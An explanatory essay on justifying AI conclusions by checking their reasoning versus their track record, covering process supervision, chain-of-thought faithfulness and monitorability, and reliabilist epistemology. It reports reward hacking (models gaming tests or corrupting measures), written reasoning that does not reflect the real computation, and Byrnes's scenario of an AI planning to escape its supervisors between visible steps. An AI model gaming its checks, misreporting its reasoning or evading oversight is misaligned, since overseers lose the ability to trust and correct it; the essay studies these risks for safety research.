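# Justifying AI conclusions by their reasoning process, and the model transparency this requires

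## What it means to justify a conclusion by its process

People can justify accepting an AI system's conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on whether a piece of code is secure, in two broad ways. *Process-based justification* relies on checking the steps that led to the conclusion. *Outcome-based justification* relies on how often the system's results have proved right. The distinction is older than AI and applies to any source of claims, including people.

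An archaeologist can work out the age of a stone tool from the sediment around it. Iron-bearing minerals in the layer preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they settled. The field has reversed many times, and geologists know roughly when. If the tool lies where its maker dropped it, it is about as old as the layer. The research organisation Ought used this case in a 2022 essay on supervising AI as an example of a result that people trust because of the reasoning behind it. If the archaeologist instead sent the tool to a dating service and got back only a number, there might still be good reason to believe it. For example, if the service had dated fifty objects whose ages historians already knew, and came close on forty-eight, that record would be evidence that its date for the tool is also close.

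These grounds fail in different ways. The sediment argument fails if one of its steps is false, for instance if a burrowing animal carried the tool down into an older layer, and anyone who knows the argument knows where to look for such a fault. The service's record misleads if the fifty-first object differs from the other fifty in some way that matters, and nobody can tell from the record what that difference might be. In practice, the two also depend on each other. The archaeologist trusts the magnetometer largely because magnetometers have been accurate before, so a process-based justification usually relies on some outcome-based one. And scoring the dating service requires some other way of finding out how old the test objects are.

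### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that produces text piece by piece. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers the units compute while the model handles an input, and they change with every word.

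Developers set a model's weights through training. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they first run enormous amounts of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (pre-training). They then refine the model (post-training), often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises unwanted ones. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. Elsewhere it often comes from a *reward model*, which developers train to score another model's work. Reward models can score the answer (outcome reward models) or the steps leading to it (process reward models).

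Many current models write at some length before they answer, and this text is called their *chain of thought*, or written reasoning. The same report illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A model with one went through the clues first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Both produced text that reads like reasons, but the first model wrote its reasons after its answer, so they cannot have produced it. The second model wrote its reasons first, and since a model takes in its own earlier text as it writes, they could have produced its answer. The order alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

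### Three things called "process"

In discussions of AI, "process" can mean the model's reasoning, that is, the written or internal steps that led from a particular question to its answer. It can also mean the procedure that trained the model, or the developer's organisational safeguards, such as audits and human review. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence about one process is often poor evidence about the others.

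Developers know the training procedure in full because they designed it, but this doesn't tell them how the model reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Good safeguards don't reveal the reasoning either. A company can keep careful records, test its system thoroughly and offer every customer an appeal, and still have no idea why the model turned down a particular loan.

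Sources use "process-based", "outcome-based" and "justified" in different ways. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, nearly swaps the first two in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*. Its "process-based" explanations show that an organisation followed good governance in designing and using its system, and its "outcome-based" explanations set out the reasoning behind one particular decision. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, a system's decisions count as justified when people have tested it adequately and it behaves reliably, which is outcome-based justification in the terms used here. From here on, "process" means the model's reasoning.

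### Three uses of a model's reasoning

Reasoning can be a training target, evidence about the model, or an argument for the conclusion, and it must meet different requirements for each use.

Developers can treat a model's reasoning process as a target of training and reward it. *Process supervision* is training a model with feedback on its individual steps, while *outcome supervision* uses feedback on its final result only. Process supervision is a training procedure and is easily confused with the reasoning it rewards. A model trained this way may still reason badly about the next question. Either kind of feedback also leaves room for *gaming*, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. For example, a model rewarded for passing a set of software tests can learn to recognise those tests and leave the program broken, and one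 rewarded for good-looking steps can learn to produce them whether or not its reasoning is sound.

An observer can use a model's written reasoning as evidence about the model, such as whether it is making mistakes or cheating on a task. Models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) note in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, but another model can also read the text and flag problems. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what the observer is shown. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the internal computation, the raw written reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that appears in the product.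 Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, may omit hesitations and backtracking. Limited access is already a practical obstacle. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) set out to score the reasoning that preceded each model's verdict separately from the justification that defended it, but GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only summaries.

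Monitorability depends on the observer as well as on the material. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a model claimed that null characters (the markers that end a piece of text in the C programming language) would make a program write past the memory it had reserved. A jury of three AI models unanimously accepted the analysis, even though the code, reasoning and reference answer it was given contained everything needed to spot the error. Human reviewers rejected the analysis. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen in the way the model described.

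The observer with access to the internal computation relies on *interpretability*, the study of a model's activations and weights to learn what it computes. Interpretability provides evidence about the reasoning that does not depend on what the model writes.

The remaining use, and the oldest, is to treat the reasoning as an argument, which gives its reader grounds for the conclusion whoever or whatever wrote it. The reader has to be able to check a model's reasoning to use it this way. *Decomposition* helps by splitting a task into small steps that can each be judged separately. For example, the question of the stone tool's age splits into whether anything has disturbed the layer, which way its minerals point, and when the Earth's field last pointed that way. A different specialist could answer each of these. The most checkable kind of argument is the *formal proof*, which is written in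 a language that lets a computer check every step.

### A sound argument and a true report

An argument is sound when its premises are true and each step follows from what came before, while a report is true when things happened as it describes. Written reasoning can be a sound argument without being a true report, or the reverse, and much of the disagreement over whether to trust it comes from confusing the two.

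Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, describe a system with two algorithms. One identifies a bird as a western grebe. The other, which played no part in the identification, then writes a justification for it. Suppose the justification cites the long white neck and the red eye. A birdwatcher can compare these with the photograph and rightly conclude that the bird is a western grebe, even though the first algorithm may have relied on the lake in the background. Conversely, a model can make a bad inference and record it accurately in its written reasoning.

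The distinction hardly arises for some older kinds of AI. A logic program derives its answers by applying explicit rules, and this derivation both explains and justifies a decision, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says of a system named s(CASP). There is no such guarantee with a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that when training rewards only the final answer, a model can reach that answer without following the steps it wrote down.

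*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's widely used 2020 definition requires that an interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes this definition in an instruction to a model and names two ways to fall short of it: including something that was not part of the real reasoning, and omitting something that caused the answer. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a step is faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Models are often unfaithful, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews many tests in which a model followed a hint in the question without mentioning it.

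A good argument may justify a conclusion even if it doesn't describe the process that produced it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that when people explain themselves, they give reasons which, if true, make the answer make sense, rather than reporting their neural activity. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that science works this way. The reasons in a scientific paper let colleagues assess and challenge a finding, and nobody reads them as a record of the scientist's private thoughts. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, likewise distinguish transparency from an algorithm's ability to provide an understanding of why its decision is correct.

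When a reader can check every step of an argument, the argument seems enough to justify its conclusion, however the author arrived at it. A valid proof is still valid if the idea came to its author in a dream. But checking the argument is not enough in two cases. The first is when a reader wants to predict how the model will behave in the future. A sound argument for one conclusion is little evidence about the next, so the reader needs to know what actually led the model to its conclusion. The second is when an argument weighs considerations against each other, as most arguments outside mathematics do. A reader can check the considerations the model lists, but has to trust that it left out nothing important.

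### Why right answers leave the process open

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, reasoning soundly and always correctly on 60% of them and guessing on the rest with even odds. Out of 100 questions, it would get 60 right by reasoning and 20 right by luck. Its accuracy would be 80%, but a quarter of its right answers would be guesses, and checking whether each answer is correct would not show which right answers were guessed.

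Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives the general form. Let *K* be the fraction of questions to which the model knows the answer, *c* the chance that a guess is right, and *a* the accuracy. Then

*a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, and so *K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The share of right answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − *K*)*c* / *a*. When accuracy *a* is 0.8 and the chance *c* of guessing right is 0.5, *K* is 60% and a quarter of right answers are lucky guesses, as before. At the same accuracy, lucky guesses make up about 8% of right answers on questions with four options and about 3% on questions with ten.

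The formula assumes that a model either reasons its way to each answer or guesses, and accuracy alone cannot confirm this. A model that always answers "yes" will also score 80% on a test where four in five of the correct answers are "yes", without reasoning about any question. If the next test reverses those proportions, that model will score 20%, while the model that reasons on 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest should still score about 80%.

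If users see only the half-guessing model's answers, they should have 80% confidence in each one. Seeing the process would let them identify the guesses, so they could have full confidence in 60 of every 100 answers and 50% confidence in the other 40. That is much more useful to someone who has to act on a single answer. It only works if the user's view of the process is accurate, since a model could guess first and then write a plausible argument for its guess.

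The same pattern appears, less starkly, in real models on harder questions. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a blind guess is almost never right. One model, nemotron-3-super, got 80% of the problems right. Its correct solutions still averaged 0.17 defects that the panel rated fatal, compared with 2.31 in its wrong ones. The panel can also make mistakes, so the 0.17 is a rough figure.

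Yeadon and colleagues had physicists as well as models check solutions for errors. They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and excluded multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. Of these solutions, 130 were right with no error, 83 were wrong, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. The counts are approximate, because the human and AI annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time. Most of the 24 false steps were later corrected, not needed for the answer, made in a side remark, or too small to change the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. In one of them, the question was whether the frequency of a violin's resonance moves up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of the resonance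 falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

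## The safety argument for supervising steps instead of results

Physicists could mark the solution to the violin problem because the problem had a known answer. Many of the questions that people most want help with won't have a known answer for years. Nobody can yet check a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years, or say whether a new AI policy was wise.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun started from this difficulty in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the 2022 Ought essay that used the stone tool example. They argued that developers should build AI systems from steps that people understand, and supervise those steps directly, instead of training a whole system on its final results.

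### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Many important tasks don't produce outcomes in time for anyone to train on them.
2. Where developers do have a measure of outcomes, a capable enough system will learn to game it.
3. People can split important tasks into steps that make sense on their own, and can judge each step.
4. A system built from such steps doesn't need outcome data, and it has no outcome measure to game.

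If all four hold, process supervision is safer and more useful for long-range questions. Ought added that developers should adopt it early, because it is hard to turn a system trained on outcomes back into one made of understandable steps.

Forecasting over decades, government policy, institutional planning and AI safety research are among the tasks without timely outcomes. Data is plentiful for tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Developers who rely on outcomes will therefore tend to produce AI that is better at persuading people of a policy than at working out whether the policy is good.

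The premise about gaming depends on the difficulty of specifying what people want. No one can turn an instruction like "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them" into a measurement, so developers use a substitute, such as whether users say they are satisfied. A weak system can raise its score only by doing the job better, but a much stronger one might find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions that measure its performance. Ought thought this could end with AI systems taking control from people. This was a forecast, and the essay said that AI systems in 2022 were not yet good at gaming their measures.

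Ought illustrated supervising steps with a literature review. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They first specify what kind of iron they mean, what benefit they hope for, and how they will decide. They then search for papers and check whether each one addresses their question in people like them, is a randomised trial or an analysis that pools several, and has a low enough risk of bias. They discard any study that fails a check and summarise the rest. If none remain, they loosen the question and search again.

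A language model could carry out each of these steps, and a person could check most of them by opening the paper. If a developer instead trained a model to go straight from the question to an answer, and rewarded it according to readers' ratings, the readers would favour answers that sound right, because they don't know whether iron would help them. Waiting to see how their health turned out would be slow, and many things besides iron affect health.

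The procedure has gaps, and Ought called it far from great. A reader who checks every study in the review won't see those the search missed, and someone who keeps loosening the question will eventually find a study that seems to answer it. But a person can look for these faults and often fix one by changing a single step.

### Where the idea came from

Ought said that the essay contained almost no new ideas and gave Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato, two AI safety researchers, most of the credit for any it did contain. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI that imitated human judgments would copy their mistakes, while one that learned from how well transit systems worked over the long term would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data.

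In a proposed method called iterated amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, such as questions about cost, usefulness and risk, gives each to a copy of the AI, and combines the answers. The developers then train the AI to produce the combined answer by itself. The improved AI can help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five computing puzzles. In one, the AI had to say where an item in a list would end up after many repeats of the same shuffle. For sixteen shuffles, the question splits into where the item is after eight, and where an item starting there would be after eight more. The AI learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. However,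 a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments are no evidence that people can split messier problems.

Iterated amplification also discards the steps once training is over. The finished model answers directly, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it would generally not follow the person's procedure. The steps justify the answers it learned from, but they don't show how it reaches new ones. Ought's proposal avoids this by keeping the steps in the working system. In a question-answering system, for example, one network would write search queries, another would pick out relevant passages and a third would summarise them. People could read what the networks passed to each other.

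Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, proposed process feedback for a different reason, which is that reasoning can be bad even when nobody can fault its results. For example, an AI might conclude that good conduct is whatever its users reward. As long as users reward only good conduct, the AI behaves well, and feedback on its behaviour gives it no reason to change. But its view also gives it no reason to avoid manipulating users into rewarding it. People would need to be able to object to the view itself. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that some feedback would be difficult or impossible to express without process feedback.

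Demski wanted this feedback to reach the whole system, including the part that interprets feedback, because otherwise nobody would correct that part if it went wrong. In later work, Demski applied the same idea to trust: an AI should defer to its own future conclusions only if it would reach them legitimately, not by manipulating the people who train it. These ideas require more transparency than Ought's proposal. A supervisor of the iron review needs to see only what each component produces, while Demski's supervisor has to see thinking that the AI may never write down. Demski acknowledged that people can't expect to understand every model well enough to give the right feedback.

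### How errors add up over many steps

Splitting a task into steps creates more places to go wrong. Suppose an argument needs all 50 of its steps to be right, and whether each step is right is independent of the others. A reader who is rightly 99% sure of each step should be only about 61% sure (0.99⁵⁰) that the whole argument holds.

In a 50-step argument where each step is 99% reliable, the chance that every step is right is about 60%. If a checker catches nine in ten of the errors and someone corrects them, each step becomes 99.9% reliable, and that chance rises to about 95%. The checker doesn't need to know the final answer, so this works for questions whose answers nobody will know for decades.

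Another way to reduce errors is to ask a model for the same step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If *p* is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the right answer wins with probability

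*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 0.99 and the winner needs a lead of two, the chance of getting a step right is 99.99%, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right is about 99.5%. This takes just over two answers per step on average, so roughly doubling the work raises the chance of success from 61% to 99.5%.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They accepted an answer only once it led by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took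 as signs of confusion. The system completed the puzzle without any errors.

Small steps make the voting affordable. Two attempts will usually match on a single move but rarely on every one of a thousand moves, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each vote.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a model gets a particular step wrong six times in ten, always in the same way, voting with a required lead of two lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 31%. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves with much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Separate checkers can also make the same mistake, as the three AI jurors did when they all accepted the mistaken analysis of null characters. A vote establishes which answer the model usually gives,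 without checking the reasoning behind it. The case for believing that answer is that the model is usually right about steps of this kind, which is outcome-based justification on a small scale.

### Whether hard tasks can be divided

The Towers of Hanoi is an easy puzzle to divide, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight that produces one, and they tested only the first. They leave open whether some important problems are ones nobody can divide, or whose division would take too much computation to find. The question matters a great deal for Ought's argument, because a single essential part that people can neither split nor judge leaves the conclusion in doubt.

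There is a little evidence from human participants. Ought (2020) wrote structured arguments for claims about film reviews and divided the evaluation so that each participant had very little context. When participants saw a claim without any supporting argument, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument to evaluate, they did better, and could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. Ought called the analysis exploratory and noted limitations in its methods. Film reviews are also short, and claims about them are far simpler than claims about economic policy.

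Christiano and colleagues replied to the worry about indivisible tasks by arguing that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of an AI working together do even slightly better than one copy alone, their joint answer is worth learning from. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of an AI trained only to solve the problem would not have. This is a good reply if the aim is to train a better model, but much weaker if the aim is to justify a conclusion. An answer that is 10% more likely to be right is a useful training example, but someone relying on the steps as an argument needs them to cover everything the conclusion depends on.

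Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. A mathematician who can't explain how the key idea of a proof came to them may still be able to write the proof out in steps that a colleague can check. So people may be able to verify a solution in small pieces even if nobody could have found it that way. This is less likely for a judgment that weighs many considerations at once, such as which of two transit designs would serve a city better.

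### The pull of end-to-end training

Even when a task can be divided into steps, developers may not keep the steps separate. Ought conceded that developers could almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training all its parts together, which is called end-to-end training. Suppose a company builds the iron review out of separate components and then adjusts them all to raise its readers' ratings. The component labelled as picking out relevant passages will gradually start picking whatever leads to a well-liked summary, so its label will no longer describe what it does.

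MuZero, an AI system that plays Go, chess and shogi, is an example. Its developers trained all its parts jointly to predict rewards. One part takes a game state and a move and produces the next state, as a model of the game would, but these "states" need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist this pressure. Any proposed change would come with reasons, and an evaluator inside the system would reject a change that blurred a component's role, even if it improved results. In a comment on Ought's essay, a reader named Ivan asked why a system's owners would install such an evaluator when they are under pressure to improve results. Ivan thought reuse was a better hope, because it would give owners a commercial reason to keep the parts separate. For example, using one general vision network for many kinds of robot arm is cheaper than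 training a new system for each. Another reply in the comments was that owners should worry about a system tuned only to results, because it may fail in conditions that its training didn't cover.

Insisting on understandable steps could still greatly limit what people can use AI for. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People could build the accelerator and see whether it works, or they could refuse. If they always refused, they would permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. Building it is reasonable if a failure would only waste money. People cannot take this approach with decisions that they can neither test in advance nor reverse, which are the decisions that most concerned Ought.

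Another commenter on Ought's essay thought supervisors should spend their limited time on specifying outcomes better. A program with thousands of hand-written lines can be harder to predict than a network trained for a known purpose in a known environment, and testers can automatically search for inputs that make the network fail. This advice is sound for something like a spam filter, where the designers can define a mistake and collect millions of examples. It doesn't help with a thirty-year forecast, because even with a better definition of success, supervisors would have to wait thirty years to check the result. But the commenter was right that readable parts don't guarantee a readable whole, since nobody can hold ten thousand clear steps in mind at once.

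Selection by outcomes can also return when a process is chosen for its results. Suppose a company writes a hundred review procedures, all of which read sensibly, and keeps the one whose answers its customers rate most highly. Every step would pass inspection, but the company would have selected for pleasing customers. Similarly, Ought placed WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, between the two approaches because the system had learned whatever search strategies led to highly rated answers.

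Ought thought that small amounts of outcome-based training in largely process-based systems would probably be fine. Some reliance on results is unavoidable. For example, randomised trials are preferred in the iron review partly because other kinds of study have misled people. But researchers also understand why randomisation helps, so they could defend the preference without citing its track record. Relying on results is more dangerous when a company keeps a step only because the ratings went up.

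### What happens inside a step

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, raised a more basic objection, that each step supervisors see is itself the outcome of thinking nobody has seen. For example, an AI asked to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor used in cars, might alternate between thinking and printing the next step of its plan. The printouts look like a process, but the AI might have spent the time between them working out how to escape its supervisors' control.

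Byrnes was mainly assessing a version of process supervision by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and expected Ought's version to rely on different ingredients. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for hours unobserved, as long as it has no contact with the outside world. Supervisors then judge some of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and train it only on those judgments. Byrnes agreed that this avoids rewarding an AI for getting better results by quietly acquiring money or influence, because the judgment comes before the results. The method doesn't rule out an AI that behaves well throughout training and later acts on aims of its own, and it leaves the AI with a reason to make its proposals look better than they are.

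Byrnes thought that supervising an AI's steps would make it far less capable, possibly unable to do anything significant. Deep into designing an aeroplane, for example, the AI might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This might be an excellent question, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from a thousand others that sound just as sensible. To judge it, the supervisor might have to redo much of the work. Byrnes based this view on an expectation that future AI will learn by reinforcement in roughly the way a brain does, and warned that the conclusion might not apply to language models.

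Ought's answer to unseen thinking was for developers to limit how much computation each component does out of sight and how much information passes between components in a form people can't read. A component that reads one paper and reports whether it describes a randomised trial has little opportunity to plan anything. Its developers would also need a good argument that it will do its job, but they wouldn't need to know what each internal unit computes.

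Ought called decomposition and interpretability complementary because decomposition reduces what is hidden and interpretability can examine what remains. The better developers get at dividing tasks, the less they have to rely on reading a model's internals or on methods for getting it to reveal what it knows. Ought expected the danger to be greatest when a model can hide knowledge on the scale of a new branch of science, and a small component with little memory is less able to do that.

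Byrnes accepted that small enough steps would remove the worry about hidden plans, but doubted that an AI restricted to them could do much useful work. The million-move Towers of Hanoi result is evidence against this doubt for tasks where someone already has the plan. If the AI has to find the plan itself, developers may need to allow larger steps, which would make the safety case depend more on interpretability.

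### The race after 2022

Ought described supervising steps and supervising results as competitors in a race. It thought supervising steps was ahead in 2022, because most software used little machine learning, and used it for small, well-defined jobs such as ranking search results. But end-to-end training had already replaced more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and OpenAI and DeepMind had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps. Ought was unsure which approach would win, and suggested that impressive results from feedback on steps might shift researchers towards it.

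OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that feedback on steps improved performance more than feedback on answers. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, since the method directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse. The company behind Elicit, a research assistant that began at Ought, still builds it by breaking tasks into parts that people can understand, and is betting that process-based systems will come to dominate.

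Developers nevertheless made outcome supervision an important part of training reasoning models, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Ought's argument was never strongest in these fields, because outcomes there are quick and easy to obtain. The success of outcome supervision in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how to train an AI for policy advice. But a government may take policy advice from a model that learned to reason on mathematics and programming problems, even though nothing can check the model's answers to policy questions.

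The resulting models don't clearly belong at either end of Ought's spectrum. Ought expected end-to-end training to produce systems whose parts nobody could interpret in isolation. But developers can now reward a model only for its final answers and still get pages of reasoning in ordinary language, which a reader can check much as they would check the iron review. Unlike the iron review, which people built to follow its steps, such a model need not follow the steps it writes.

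## Whether trust needs reasons or only a track record

A model that doesn't follow the steps it writes may still be right almost every time. Someone who could establish this might rely on the answers and ignore the steps. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether trust needs reasons or only a track record, and doctors, regulators and courts now face specific cases of this question.

### Reasons and reliability

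*Internalists* hold that a belief is justified only if the person who holds it has access to what justifies it, such as evidence they could cite. *Externalists* deny this. The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one whose beliefs are mostly true, though not necessarily all true. The share of true beliefs presumably has to be well above half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives sight, memory and good reasoning as examples of reliable processes, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable ones. Someone who knows nothing about optics or the brain can therefore be justified in believing what they see.

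The name "process reliabilism" is misleading in discussions of AI, because the theory usually supports outcome-based justification. Goldman's "process" is whatever produces the belief, and the believer doesn't have to check its steps or even know what they are. When someone believes what an AI tells them, the process includes the AI's whole computation, and the usual evidence that it is reliable is how often the AI has been right. But people can also learn that a process is reliable by understanding it. An engineer who knows how a thermometer works can expect it to be accurate before testing it.

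The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, but BonJour thought Norman wasn't justified in holding the belief. Someone who gets an answer without reasons from an unfamiliar website that happens to run an excellent model is in much the same position.

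Norman's beliefs would be better justified if he had a list of his past successes. An internalist can accept this because the list is evidence that Norman has access to. Internalists and externalists can therefore both approve of trusting an AI with a known track record. In practice, they disagree about what such a record is good enough for.

The track record must also come from a source other than the AI. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full. After many such notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank independently. A person who asks an AI a hundred questions, believes every answer and counts a hundred successes makes the same mistake. For thirty-year forecasts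 and the other slow-to-check questions that concerned Ought, a better record may be hard to compile.

Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilism remains one of the leading theories of justification despite its well-known problems. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt it towards machine learning, which would explain why they use systems whose workings they can't see. But the paper distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being morally justified in acting on it, and reliability alone may not be enough for the second.

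### Computational reliabilism

Long before language models, scientists relied on computer simulations with more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such a process *epistemically opaque*, meaning that the person relying on it doesn't know all the elements that bear on its results. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation.

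Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, replied that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They called this view computational reliabilism, and named four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
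- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether models built in different ways agree. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other linked whole populations through travel.
- The past successes and failures of the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek considered rather weak by itself.

This theory is stricter than Goldman's, in which a process can justify a belief even if nobody knows the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons to think it is reliable, and those reasons need support of their own. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents. If the program that supplies the random numbers produces a hidden pattern, the results are suspect however good the rest of the simulation is. Durán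 and Formanek admitted they couldn't say where this chain of checks ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning and contrasted it with transparency. In one example, a team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to pick out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A diagram of the links in the data shows that baricitinib acts on proteins that help the virus enter cells and on the signals that drive inflammation, while several rival drugs do less. A pharmacologist could check each link and would then have a process-based justification. Durán's alternative relies on facts about how people built and tested the system, such as the past success of its search method and the involvement of physicians and chemists. Either justification would be a good reason to put baricitinib into a clinical trial, but the trial would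 still be necessary.

Durán's other main example shows why a good score may not be enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would rank a random criminal's photo as more criminal than a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found a real pattern in the original photos. But Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal. Being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about these connects them to the shape of a face.

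Durán also thinks that transparency wouldn't help here, because a list of the facial features behind the network's verdicts would only describe how it got its score. This seems wrong, because someone who learns that the network called a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth can see that this is a bad argument. Durán's own objection, that facial features have no bearing on the conclusion, is a criticism of the network's reasoning. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of transparency could reply this way. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) likewise sees a major challenge to the theory in the possibility that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability.

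A different criticism is that reliability depends on the user as well as the computer. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt add that the more harm a mistake could do, the more reliable the process has to be. Most users can't judge any of this for themselves, so they depend on independent certifiers.

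*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as one sign of reliability among several. On this approach, the person and the AI need a track record as a team. A hospital would have to know how often its doctors are right when they use the AI, which it couldn't learn from the AI's score in a laboratory.

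### Why a decision is correct

Muralidharan and Savulescu focus more on what helps people decide whether to follow an AI's advice than on when people may believe the AI. They argue that people need to know what makes a decision correct, and that this matters more than how the algorithm reached it.

In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would spoil his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His physician, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. An AI recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with several things that matter in his case. If Susan learns only how the AI reached its recommendation, she will see that ethnicity played a part and may wrongly dismiss the recommendation. She will notice that she overlooked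 how much shared meals matter to Dave if she reads an argument for palliative care that mentions food.

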